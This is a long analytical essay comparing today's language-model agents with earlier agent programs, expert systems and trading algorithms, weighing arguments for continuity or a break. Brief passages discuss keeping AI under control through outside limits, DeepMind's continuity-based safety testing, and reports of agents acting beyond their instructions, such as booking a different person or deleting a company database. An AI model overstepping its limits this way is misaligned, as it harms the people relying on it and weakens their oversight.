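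Agents from different makers also needed a way to communicate. Around 1990, a research project backed by ARPA, the American defence research agency, concluded that this would take three layers of language. The first gives the content a formal structure, the second defines the vocabulary, and the third marks what the sender is doing, such as asking, informing or requesting. The project's language for the third layer, KQML, drew on the work of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle on how people use words to perform actions. The standards body FIPA later produced a similar language.

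Much of this has a counterpart in current agents. Botti compares an agent's choice of tools with an older agent's choice from its repertoire of actions. A "planner" model that hands subtasks to "executor" models resembles the older hierarchical planning. For the warehouse agent, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Agents of the 1990s | The warehouse agent |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Stock figures, emails and search results in the model's input |
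| Desires | The instruction to "keep us supplied cheaply" |
| Intentions | The plan that the model writes before it acts |
| Repertoire of actions | Database, email, web search and purchase form |
| Library of plans | None, since the model composes the steps itself |
| Messages with a defined type and meaning | A fixed format for tool calls, but ordinary English for emails |

### What current agents lack by the older standard

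Dignum and Dignum (2025), two researchers from the older field, think the match is much looser than this table suggests. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, they check current agents for ten of the field's concepts. They find six absent or nearly so, including explicit beliefs and intentions, negotiation, social norms, and records of who is trustworthy. The other four, including joint planning and defined messages, exist only in a weak or improvised form.

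Dignum and Dignum's main complaint is that a language model's goals and commitments are implicit. In a BDI program, an intention is a piece of data that other code can inspect and test. They give the example of a program that books flights. Its designer can limit how far from the direct route it searches, and it gives up once it has tried every option within that limit, so it never books a trip from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. A user can put the same limits in a language model's prompt, but models often do badly with several numerical constraints at once.

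Plain English also causes trouble because the same sentence could be a request for what an agent already knows or a request to find out. The older languages treat these as two different types of request. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor to the university and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent should answer if it already has the time on file, but it should certainly not write to the visitor to find out and explain who is asking.

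The two designs also fail differently. An older agent that lacks the knowledge to act does nothing and asks the user, while an agent with a language model nearly always acts anyway. If asked to arrange a meeting with someone who is busy, it may book somebody else who is free. Dignum and Dignum consider this worse than doing nothing, because other agents may act on the mistake before anyone notices. They suggest starting from a traditional agent and using language models for specific parts, with the traditional code checking the results.

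Some of their claims are too sweeping, such as the claim that most current systems keep no memory of a partner's behavior from one interaction to the next. Botti lists long-term memory among the main capabilities of the new agent software, and a developer could easily use it to store a supplier's record. Their central point doesn't depend on this claim, because a stored note that Supplier A delivered late is still only text that the model may ignore.

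### A definition that includes the thermostat

If Botti is right, the word "agentic" makes the idea sound newer than it is, and developers should read the older literature before they build, which could save them work. In some early experiments, for example, groups of language-model agents got stuck asking each other questions, and researchers on multi-agent systems had been studying coordination problems for decades.

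The argument doesn't show that nothing important has changed. Botti's own first example of an agent is a thermostat, one of the simplest controllers. A definition that covers both a thermostat and the warehouse agent would cover them however different they were in other respects. (Some people who think agents are a break call this kind of matching "conceptual retrofitting".)

The definition of an agent leaves out how the agent makes decisions, as Botti's diagram shows. The diagram has an arrow in for perceptions, an arrow out for actions, and between them a box with a question mark, which a designer can fill with planning software, a language model or some other technique. Older systems already differed from one another in this decision-making part, so the continuity Botti describes is in how the parts are connected. In Henderson and Clark's scheme, the language-model agent would be a modular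 innovation, a new kind of component in an old arrangement. On the separate question of whether the new component works on a new principle, Botti does not much play down the difference, calling a model that can break an arbitrary instruction into steps "a leap in capability" over a BDI program with a fixed library of plans.

Dignum and Dignum's findings cast some doubt on whether language-model agents share even the old arrangement. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores beliefs and intentions separately and connects them through a defined procedure. In a language-model agent, both are text that passes through the same network. So the two are similar from the outside, since both observe, decide and act, but their internal parts match much less closely.

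It is also unclear whether today's agents descend from the earlier ones. Dignum and Dignum admit that their field failed to communicate its work, and Botti suspects that new communities are rediscovering old ideas. If so, the agents are alike because two groups of engineers found similar solutions to similar problems, not because the later group built on the earlier group's work.

### AI as a normal technology

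The best-known argument for continuity focuses on society, with little about how agents work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, not as something like a separate species that will determine its own future, and they expect its largest effects to take decades.

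They reach this conclusion by separating stages that people often run together. In its current form the framework has four:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, or improve what it can do.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as coding agents, which write and test software.
3. People start to use the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organisations, laws and working habits change to take full advantage of them.

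Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the first need not produce a sudden change in the last. In his slides for a talk on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also gives each stage its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods, trials with working professionals measure products, surveys measure early use, and economic statistics measure the final stage. GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. That score was evidence about the first stage, but it was little evidence about legal work, because lawyers' work is not mainly answering exam questions.

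Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because a crash can kill someone.

Many automated decision systems remain simple because more complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds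 of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already recognised.

The final stage is the slowest, and the main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove all its machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power, kept everything else, and gained little. The large gains came only when they put power where each job needed it, rearranged the floor around the production line, and changed how they hired and trained workers. According to the economic historian Paul David, this took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station.

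### Why control stays possible

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI under control without a scientific breakthrough, and that this doesn't look especially hard. They say that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that deployment gives companies, courts and governments many chances to intervene. They add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that readers can accept this safety argument and reject their economic one, or the reverse.

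The warehouse agent's spending limit is an outside limit because it is built into the purchase form, so switching to a more capable language model would not raise it. But the limit works only as long as the manager leaves it in place and the agent has no other way to spend money. The argument about control therefore depends on people choosing to maintain such limits, unlike the argument about slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction.

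In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they apply the framework directly to agents. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for, and argue that agents have sped up only the writing. Their best evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases. This fits their explanation, but lines of code are a crude measure, and some of the gap could come from agents writing long-winded programs. They think a software engineer's job will come to resemble a crane operator's, with the machine doing the heavy lifting and a person controlling it.

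In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stories about badly supervised agents deleting a company's database make the news precisely because such carelessness is rare. They also say that nobody has good data on whether careless use is increasing, and they call this one of the most critical gaps in the evidence. Without such data, it is hard to know whether people are keeping as much control as they could.

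In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan explained why agents may be slower to replace people than their test scores suggest. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 per cent of a set of tasks. If it succeeds on the same tasks every time, a company can give it those and keep the rest for people. If instead it has a 30 per cent chance of failing on any task, it is close to useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that the agent benchmarks it examined reported the same score in both cases. The team then measured reliability separately, using models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply over that period, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

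Narayanan draws a rule of thumb from this, which is that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person. Older systems fit the rule quite well. A trading algorithm handles large sums by itself, but it can only trade. The warehouse agent can do many kinds of jobs, so by this rule its manager should approve the large orders.

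### What "normal" leaves open

If their premises hold, Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that the effects of agents will arrive gradually and that institutions will have time to respond. This argument judges agents by their reach. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that continuity with past technologies doesn't follow from gradual effects. That inference would be a bad one, but Narayanan and Kapoor may not need it. In their guide, they say they are recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also concede that many readers find the thesis almost tautological.

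An AI agent could be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still work on a principle that no earlier decision system had used. Electricity is their standard example of a normal technology, yet by Arthur's test the electric motor was a radically novel way to drive a factory's machines, because it turns a shaft by magnetism instead of steam pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly allow for sudden improvements in AI methods.

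The timetable is easier to dispute. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, identifies the premise that each advance in AI must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. Some people expect an AI that becomes superhuman at coding to acquire general skills in the process, which might let it advance in other fields without much user feedback. If they are right, developers could wait less time between advances.

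Narayanan and Kapoor have also become a little more cautious in their claims about self-improving AI. In their 2025 guide, they applied their thesis "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement", but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, this condition had moved from the footnote to the main claim. Narayanan told the audience in Seoul that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and named self-improving AI as a possible cause. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work, because the obstacles to using AI are mostly outside the laboratory. Their August essay offers early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This suggests that the exception doesn't apply yet, but two case studies can't settle the question for long.

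### The division of labour

The Marxist argument begins with the French engineer Gaspard de Prony, who had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables in the 1790s and organised the work like a factory. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group prepared the starting numbers, and several dozen clerks did the rest using only addition and subtraction. The method of differences made this possible. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and these gaps grow by 2 each time. A clerk can therefore find the next square without multiplying, by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25.

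The English mathematician Charles Babbage admired this system, and in the 1820s he designed a machine, the Difference Engine, to do the clerks' additions. De Prony had already separated out the step that the machine would take over. Babbage concluded that machinery "imitates and replaces a previous division of labour", as quoted in Spring Magazine's book review *The Eye of the Master*. Pasquinelli explains in e-flux that Babbage also saw that dividing work lets an employer calculate what each part costs. An employer who separates out the additions doesn't have to pay a mathematician's wage for them.

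In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that the organisation of labour and social relations shaped AI's inner workings, contrary to the usual account that AI researchers tried to imitate the mind or the brain. The title refers to the factory owner's point of view, which Pasquinelli finds in Babbage and which Marx reversed. On this account, AI agents are the latest of many machines that owners have used to capture workers' know-how.

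The standard here is where a machine's design came from and what it does for the employer. None of the five tests for a break covers this directly, though the test of whose skills survive comes closest. According to Monthly Review, Pasquinelli deliberately studies AI from the outside, as the automation of labour rather than as a set of problems in computational logic.

The theory fits some agent systems well. Developers often give several language models separate roles, such as planner, researcher and checker, and have them pass work to each other as office staff do. The theory also points to an effect on jobs that an engineer might miss. If the warehouse agent finds suppliers and compares quotes, the firm may no longer want an experienced buyer, only somebody cheaper to approve the orders. Pasquinelli thinks the fear that AI will fully replace jobs is misguided, and DataEthics' *AI is the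 continuation of the capitalisation of collective knowledge* quotes the book on what happens instead at platform companies: "algorithms replace management and multiply precarious jobs".

A single agent that chooses its own steps is harder for the theory to explain. De Prony's clerks followed a procedure, and Babbage built a machine that followed it too. But nobody divided the warehouse buyer's job into steps before the agent took it over. The manager typed one sentence, and the model worked out the rest. A defender of the theory could reply that the model still encodes human labour because it learned from text written by millions of people, much of it at work. That is true, but it stretches the claim a good deal, since a purchasing textbook also encodes what buyers know without copying how any office divided its tasks.

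The history in *The Eye of the Master* also stops early. Its last historical chapter is about the perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s, so applying the book's argument to language-model agents depends on its general theory. The media theorist Gary Hall complains in *30-Second Book Review No.3*, written as a prompt for a chatbot, that starting from a nineteenth-century theory of automation settles the political questions about AI in advance. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) says that *The Eye of the Master* relied mostly on the labour theory, and tries to combine that theory with other theories of automation.

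Even if the labour theory is right about every machine since Babbage, an engineer can't use it to predict how any of them will fail. The expert system with three rules and the agent with a web browser could replace the same buyer and save the same wage. But when both known suppliers have closed, the expert system stops, while the agent keeps searching and may find either a good new supplier or a convincing fake one.

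## The case for a break, and the views in between

People who see AI agents as a break disagree about what the break is. Some computer scientists think it is the mechanism, because a language model chooses actions in a way no earlier agent program did. The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks it is that machines act successfully without being intelligent. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think electricity is the wrong comparison for AI. Several other writers think agents are new in only some respects, and they are often more precise about which.

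### Two lineages of agents

Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025), in *Agentic AI*, object to comparisons like Botti's between current agents and the belief-desire-intention programs of the 1990s. They call this "conceptual retrofitting" and say it gives a false impression of continuity. They describe the arrival of language models as "not an evolution but a revolution" and divide agents into two separate lineages. A symbolic agent keeps an explicit record of the world and picks its actions with a planning algorithm. A neural agent, as they use the term, generates each step by sampling text from a language model, guided by its prompt.

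One of their examples is how agents divide up work. Some older systems used the Contract Net Protocol, which resembles an auction. A manager program announces a task, other programs reply with bids, and the manager awards the job to the most suitable bidder. A warehouse could buy seals this way if its suppliers' programs sent a price and a delivery date in a fixed format. When the warehouse agent emails Suppliers B and C for quotes, no code makes it wait for both replies or choose the better bid, so it might accept B's offer just because B answered first. The exchange looks like a Contract Net, but anyone who treated it as one would expect guarantees that the agent can't give.

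Abou Ali and Dornaika support their account with a review of 90 studies. They searched for work published between January 2018 and March 2025 and found 165 records, or 120 without duplicates. They dropped 42 after reading the titles and abstracts, and the remaining 78 all met their criteria. They then added 12 older theoretical papers to cover the foundations of the symbolic lineage.

This review can't establish that there are two lineages, because Abou Ali and Dornaika assumed so from the start. They searched for symbolic and neural agents with separate sets of keywords, then assigned each study to one lineage or the other, so their method would have produced two groups whether or not the lineages were separate. They acknowledge that this sorting sometimes oversimplifies hybrid systems. To show that the lineages are separate, a historian would have to trace who learned from whom, for instance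 by checking whether the people who built today's agent software had read the older work.

Abou Ali and Dornaika's claim that the two mechanisms are "fundamentally incompatible" is too strong, since engineers have already combined them. Bădică and colleagues describe ChatBDI, a program in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions within the older belief-desire-intention structure. In another program, NatBDI, the beliefs are ordinary sentences and developers write the plans in a restricted form of English. A language-processing model checks whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions. Abou Ali and Dornaika themselves think the future lies in hybrids.

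The more modest claim, that a planning algorithm and a language model work differently, holds up well. Anyone can check it by comparing the two mechanisms directly, without relying on the review. The claim also supports the warning about vocabulary. Calling the warehouse agent's plan an "intention" is harmless as shorthand, but misleading if it makes the manager think the agent has committed to the plan.

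### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and AI researchers define it differently, so a yes-or-no definition would invite an argument about the word. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and takes notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest by itself. Many systems could fall between these two, and there is no obvious point at which a system becomes an agent.

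They borrow part of this idea from economics, where a "principal" delegates work to an "agent" without saying exactly how to do it. Their four characteristics are easiest to understand by comparing the warehouse agent with the older designs:

- **Underspecification** means that nobody has spelled out how to reach the goal. The expert system has three rules for buying seals, while the agent has one vague sentence from the manager.
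- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which a system affects the world without a person in between. MYCIN scores low because a doctor could ignore it. The stock controller scores high, and the agent's score depends on whether the manager must approve its orders.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective. The controller, with its target of 300 seals, may beat the agent here, since "keep us supplied cheaply" is not a number.
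- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which a system's decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions look far ahead. The controller treats each stock count afresh. The agent asks for quotes now because it means to place an order later.

On this rough scoring, the agent rates much higher than the controller on underspecification and planning, about the same on directness, and possibly lower on goal-directedness. These ratings are more informative than a definition that counts both as agents.

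The ranking doesn't always follow the age of the technology, either. Chan and colleagues note that even a simple prediction program may affect the world in ways nobody intended. For example, a program that predicts clicks might get better results by changing people's interests than by improving its predictions. Such a program could be more of an agent than a new language model that only sorts suppliers' emails.

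The paper supports the case for a break less than its subject suggests. Chan and colleagues call their work a continuation of research on automated decision-making and expect many of the same harms. They say agents differ from earlier systems because they lack low-level instructions and can make long series of decisions in open-ended settings. The four characteristics come in degrees and could still increase suddenly, but they have no units, so nobody can calculate the size of any jump.

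They use the word "agency" for a practical reason: to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They find this belief in another scholar's definition of algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". They also insist that a system's agency doesn't excuse the people behind it, just as an employer can be liable for hiring someone carelessly. *Agency in Humans and AI (2026)* takes a similar middle position. It distinguishes kinds and levels of agency, traces the interest in agents back to the 1950s, and argues that systems with agency still create distinctive risks.

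### Action without intelligence

Floridi (2023) makes a bolder claim, that language models have a form of agency no culture has seen before. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, written in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that humanity had "liberated agency from intelligence". A sea wave has a simple kind of agency, in that it changes things but can't learn to change them differently. Until now, people had attributed the more flexible kind, which can learn, to animals, or to gods, angels and ghosts. Language models also act successfully and improve their behaviour, but according to Floridi they do so without understanding anything.

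The argument may show that there was a break, but if the new thing is learning to succeed without understanding, it began before language models. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved its behaviour until it could play chess better than any human, and Floridi would presumably not call it intelligent. A trading algorithm that refits its parameters to new prices does something similar on a smaller scale. The warehouse agent would be a later and more versatile example. Floridi mainly contrasts artificial agents with living or supernatural ones, and he doesn't compare one generation of machines with the next.

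Floridi's evidence that language models lack intelligence is also out of date. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT failed to answer "Laura" when he asked it for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. *AI is not normal technology* points out that one of OpenAI's models has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Floridi could reply that greater success without understanding only makes his point more striking. But if neither success nor failure can count against his claim, it is about what the word "intelligence" means and doesn't help predict what an agent will do.

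The opposite view has a similar problem. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* argues that current systems lack genuine agency because they pursue pre-programmed objectives within rigid boundaries and can't reflect critically on themselves. By that standard, no automated decision system has ever been an agent. The standard may be right for deciding whether a machine has moral status, but it can't distinguish the language model from the governor, since neither meets it.

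Floridi's later advice is more useful here. In a lecture described in the Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he suggests that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and instead ask what kind of agents these systems are.

### What to compare AI with

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the speed shows something about the institutions that adopt AI but very little about AI itself, and that a slow transformation could still be unlike any before it. It also questions the comparison with electricity, arguing that earlier technologies helped people use their minds to act on the world, whereas AI imitates the work of the mind itself.

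The contrast is false when stated that broadly. Babbage designed the Difference Engine to take over clerks' arithmetic, and MYCIN imitated a physician's diagnosis. A narrower and more plausible claim is that the new feature is generality, because each earlier machine took over one small piece of mental work, while the same language model can write to suppliers, compare quotes and test software.

The reply also warns against judging by past experience alone. It cites the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that a person who has never seen a larger river thinks a small one is mighty. If every forecast of a break had to fail because earlier ones did, no change could ever be bigger than those before it. This is a fair objection to treating history as proof, but it gives no reason to think that AI is a bigger change than earlier ones.

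The reply's best example is chess. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people teamed up with computers. He argued for years that such teams were stronger than any computer alone. By around 2013, according to the reply, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, but in chess this stopped being true. They accept this but attribute it to the machine's speed, and they expect many other fields to be different because chance limits how well anyone can do.

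The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is probably the best-known opponent of the "normal technology" view. *Understanding AI as a social technology* recalls that the journalist Ezra Klein presented the group's scenario *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as rival visions of the coming years. The group's 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that AI is abnormal because it is so general, and so like a person in some ways, that people can use it without waiting for their institutions.

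Medicine is one of the group's examples. Narayanan and Kapoor had used Epic's sepsis tool to show how slowly hospitals adopt complex models. A hospital has to buy such a tool, connect it to its records and train the staff, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion on a treatment plan by typing it into ChatGPT. The group cites a study from about 2024 in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The figure doesn't measure how often they used it or how much they relied on the answers, but it is a good reason to doubt that the history of specialised hospital software is a guide to how language models spread.

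Yet the group does not predict a sudden jump. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, but writes that "there are no discontinuities in our model". It compares its curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. So two camps that disagree about nearly everything else both expect continuous curves, though they disagree about how steep the curves will be and where they lead.

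*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises a different objection. It notes that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a broad range of human tasks, and argues that a world where this has happened would be highly abnormal even if it arrived on his timetable. The objection is partly to the word "normal", which Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant as a category for sorting technologies. But it also shows that someone could accept their whole forecast and still call the result a break by the standard of reach.

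### Old names and new machinery

Bădică and colleagues agree with Botti that terms such as "agentic AI" are "new buzzwords" for an established field. In the same paper, they say language models represent "a completely different architectural and philosophical approach" from earlier knowledge-based systems. The two statements are compatible because the field's older terms describe what an agent does, whatever its architecture.

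They illustrate this with the objects that agents use. In some older systems, a programmer could create an "artifact", such as a shared document, and define which operations it allowed. An agent used it by following a plan that already contained the right operation. A language-model agent instead works out during the task which tool to call and what input to give it. This makes it better at handling new situations but harder to predict and check.

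Artifacts also persist and keep track of their own state, whereas a tool is often only a description in the prompt. Suppose the warehouse runs two agents that both notice seals are low. A shared order book, built as an artifact, could lock the entry for seals while one agent places an order. With an ordinary purchase form, both agents might buy 180 seals unless someone had added a lock. The earlier researchers worked on this problem, so anyone who dismisses their work because the architecture is new may have to solve it again.

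Botti complains that companies have given old ideas a new name. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that they have given new technology an old name. Neural network researchers had spent years using terms such as "machine learning" and "deep learning". He thinks they returned to "artificial intelligence" because the public knew it from films and novels. Both could be right, since a technology's name is poor evidence of whether its mechanism is old or new.

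Haigh compares the AI that dominated from the 1970s to the 1990s with AI today. The main rows of his table are roughly these:

| | 20th-century AI | 21st-century AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Huge hype | Even more hype |
| Computers | Needs the fastest | Needs the fastest |
| What the name covers | An arbitrary collection of technologies | An arbitrary collection of technologies |
| Connection to human thought | Loose | Loose |
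| Setting and money | Universities, government funds | Companies, investors |
| Method | Symbols and searches guided by rules of thumb | Neural networks and statistical prediction |
| Source of the rules | People write them | The system trains itself on masses of data |
| Form of the knowledge | Explicit code | Spread across the network's weights |
| Use | Rare outside the laboratory | Wide, on large technology platforms |

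The similarities mostly concern hype, hardware and naming, while the rows on method, rules and knowledge all show a change, which supports the case for a break in how the systems work. But the table compares two periods in the history of AI, so it leaves out controllers and much of algorithmic trading. The two periods are also less distinct than they look. Haigh notes that hidden Markov models, the statistical method that launched the big-data approach in the 1980s, already used large amounts of data to choose a plausible next word.

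This ancestry doesn't rule out a break under Arthur's test, which only requires a principle to be new to its purpose. Predicting the next word was an old idea, but using it to decide what to do next was new. A trading algorithm may already act on a prediction learned from data, but a programmer usually writes the rule that turns the prediction into an order. In the warehouse agent, the text the model predicts becomes the order when the scaffold executes it.

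Haigh's examples of chatbot failure are out of date. Around 2024, he gave ChatGPT six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door doubles the contestant's chance of winning. ChatGPT explained this correctly, but when Haigh changed the story so that the host revealed the car, it still advised switching to the other closed door. He concluded that it was only pretending to reason. He also wrote that ChatGPT did not search the web, which current agents do routinely. His tests are good evidence about chatbots of that time, but his table doesn't depend on them.

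### Tests for a rupture

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with fifty years of computing for its continuity. He thinks all three comparisons are right, and proposes five tests to show whether continuity is giving way to something else:

- **Forecasts.** Do simple models of how performance grows with resources still predict what AI can do, or do they suddenly fail in many fields?
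- **Self-improvement.** Do systems substantially improve their own training, testing or deployment without human oversight?
- **Governance.** Do audits and incident reports reduce harm, or does harm grow faster than oversight?
- **Resources.** Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
- **Absorption.** Do labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or do changes overwhelm them within months?

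In 2025, Makrehchi found signs of both regimes. Performance still followed scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training, but large models had also unexpectedly learned to handle many different tasks and to use tools. He suggests asking "Where are we on both curves?" instead of which view is right.

The tests are useful as a watch list because each names something people can observe, but they set a very high bar. Makrehchi defines a rupture as a "singularity", after which familiar laws, trends and methods of government stop working. He says history contains no examples, and he lists the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons among the nearest cases. A standard that the Industrial Revolution doesn't meet is little help in judging whether an AI agent differs in kind from an expert system. The jet engine, for example, moved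 aircraft in a new way but would have passed all the equivalent tests for continuity.

### Why a safety plan assumes continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They plan to test their safety methods on each generation of models and fix what fails. That works only if the next generation isn't far more capable than the last, so they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort.

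Sudden improvements are acceptable if they are rare, if each one affects only a narrow skill, and if none takes a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step.

The assumption allows progress to be sudden in calendar time. Suppose a model's score rises by ten points every time total research effort doubles. Human researchers take two years to double that effort, and then AI researchers double it in a month. The score still follows a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings, but it turns sharply upwards when plotted against time. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of a large jump of this kind once AI can do expert research on AI, and they would still count it as continuous. AI Impacts measures jumps in years, so the same event could be a discontinuity by its method.

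Part of their evidence is AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare in technology generally. The rest comes from studies of language models, all from before 2025. In one, researchers could predict average scores on broad sets of tasks to within about 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Scores on single tasks were less regular, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step. The two they describe involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more.

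Some apparent jumps come from how people score the answers. Suppose a purchase form has ten fields, and a model fills in each one correctly with probability p, independently of the rest. It gets the whole form right with probability p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.99, the share of perfect forms goes from about 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent and then to 90 per cent. Someone counting correct forms would see a useless system become a good one, even though the number of correct fields rose steadily. Shah and colleagues admit that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, as the warehouse does because it needs the whole form to be right.

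Their evidence has a gap that matters especially for agents. In many of these studies, researchers changed the size of the model but not the scaffold, which is what turns a model into an agent. Shah and colleagues accept that better scaffolds might produce larger jumps. They particularly worry that someone outside a laboratory could find a scaffold that greatly improves models already on sale, which would give users everywhere abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

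A large enough change of paradigm would overturn the assumption, and they say they would then have to rethink their whole approach. One example they give is a shift to systems that, like expert systems, make little use of learning. This suggests that the earlier move in the other direction, from written rules to learned models, was also a change of paradigm. Smooth progress since then wouldn't contradict that, just as the switch from propellers to jet engines was a break even though jet engines then improved steadily.

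### Where the sides part

The disagreements about what counts as real agency or a normal technology may never end, but five others are partly about facts.

Both sides accept that specialists supplied an expert system's rules and that a language model learns from data. They disagree about whether this difference changes how a system fails and how people can repair it, or only saves the builders from having to interview specialists.

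If trading algorithms got into trouble because they reacted to one another too quickly for people to intervene, then AI agents that interact with other agents should be vulnerable to the same problem, however they work internally. Someone who sees agents as a break with earlier systems would also expect new failures, because agents can misunderstand, mislead and persuade one another in ordinary language.

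The two sides disagree more sharply about human supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their work time controlling AI, and factory operators have done a similar job for decades. Their critics doubt that people can keep supervising a system that does the work better than they do.

Measured capability and the speed of adoption are easier to check against data. A discontinuity in the capability trend would count against both Shah and colleagues and the AI Futures Project, if it appeared on the kind of graph each has in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor think cautious institutions will set the pace of adoption, while the AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users will. To tell which is right, researchers need to know how much work people hand over to agents, because the number of people who have tried one is compatible with either view.

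## Expert systems: whether learned knowledge makes a different kind of system

If expert systems and language models fail in similar ways, and people can check and repair them with similar effort, then learning from data has mainly spared builders the work of interviewing experts. Two early expert systems, MYCIN and XCON, are documented well enough for a comparison. MYCIN's builders at Stanford wrote a 700-page book about it, including what went wrong. XCON checked and completed orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and became the showpiece of the expert-system industry.

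### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, translates a few of them from computer code into English. One amounts to this:

- IF nobody has identified the organism for certain, and it stains gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows in oxygen,
- THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

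(The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. The Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*.)

The inference engine used backward chaining, which means that it started from the question and worked back to the facts it needed:

1. The program takes a goal, such as identifying the organism.
2. It looks up every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal.
3. It treats each condition in those rules as a new goal, and looks for rules that could settle it.
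4. When it needs a basic fact, such as the result of a stain, it asks the doctor.
5. If all the conditions of a rule hold, it draws the conclusion. If it can't establish one of them, it ignores the rule.

A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. At any of them the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule that needed the answer. A second WHY displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had established a fact. The program took these answers from a log of the rules it had run, so they described what it had done.

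Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so most rules included a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In the rule above it is 0.8. If the doctor is only 0.9 sure that the organism is rod-shaped, the program multiplies the two numbers and gets 0.72. When two rules support the same conclusion, it combines their certainty factors like this:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂(1 − CF₁)

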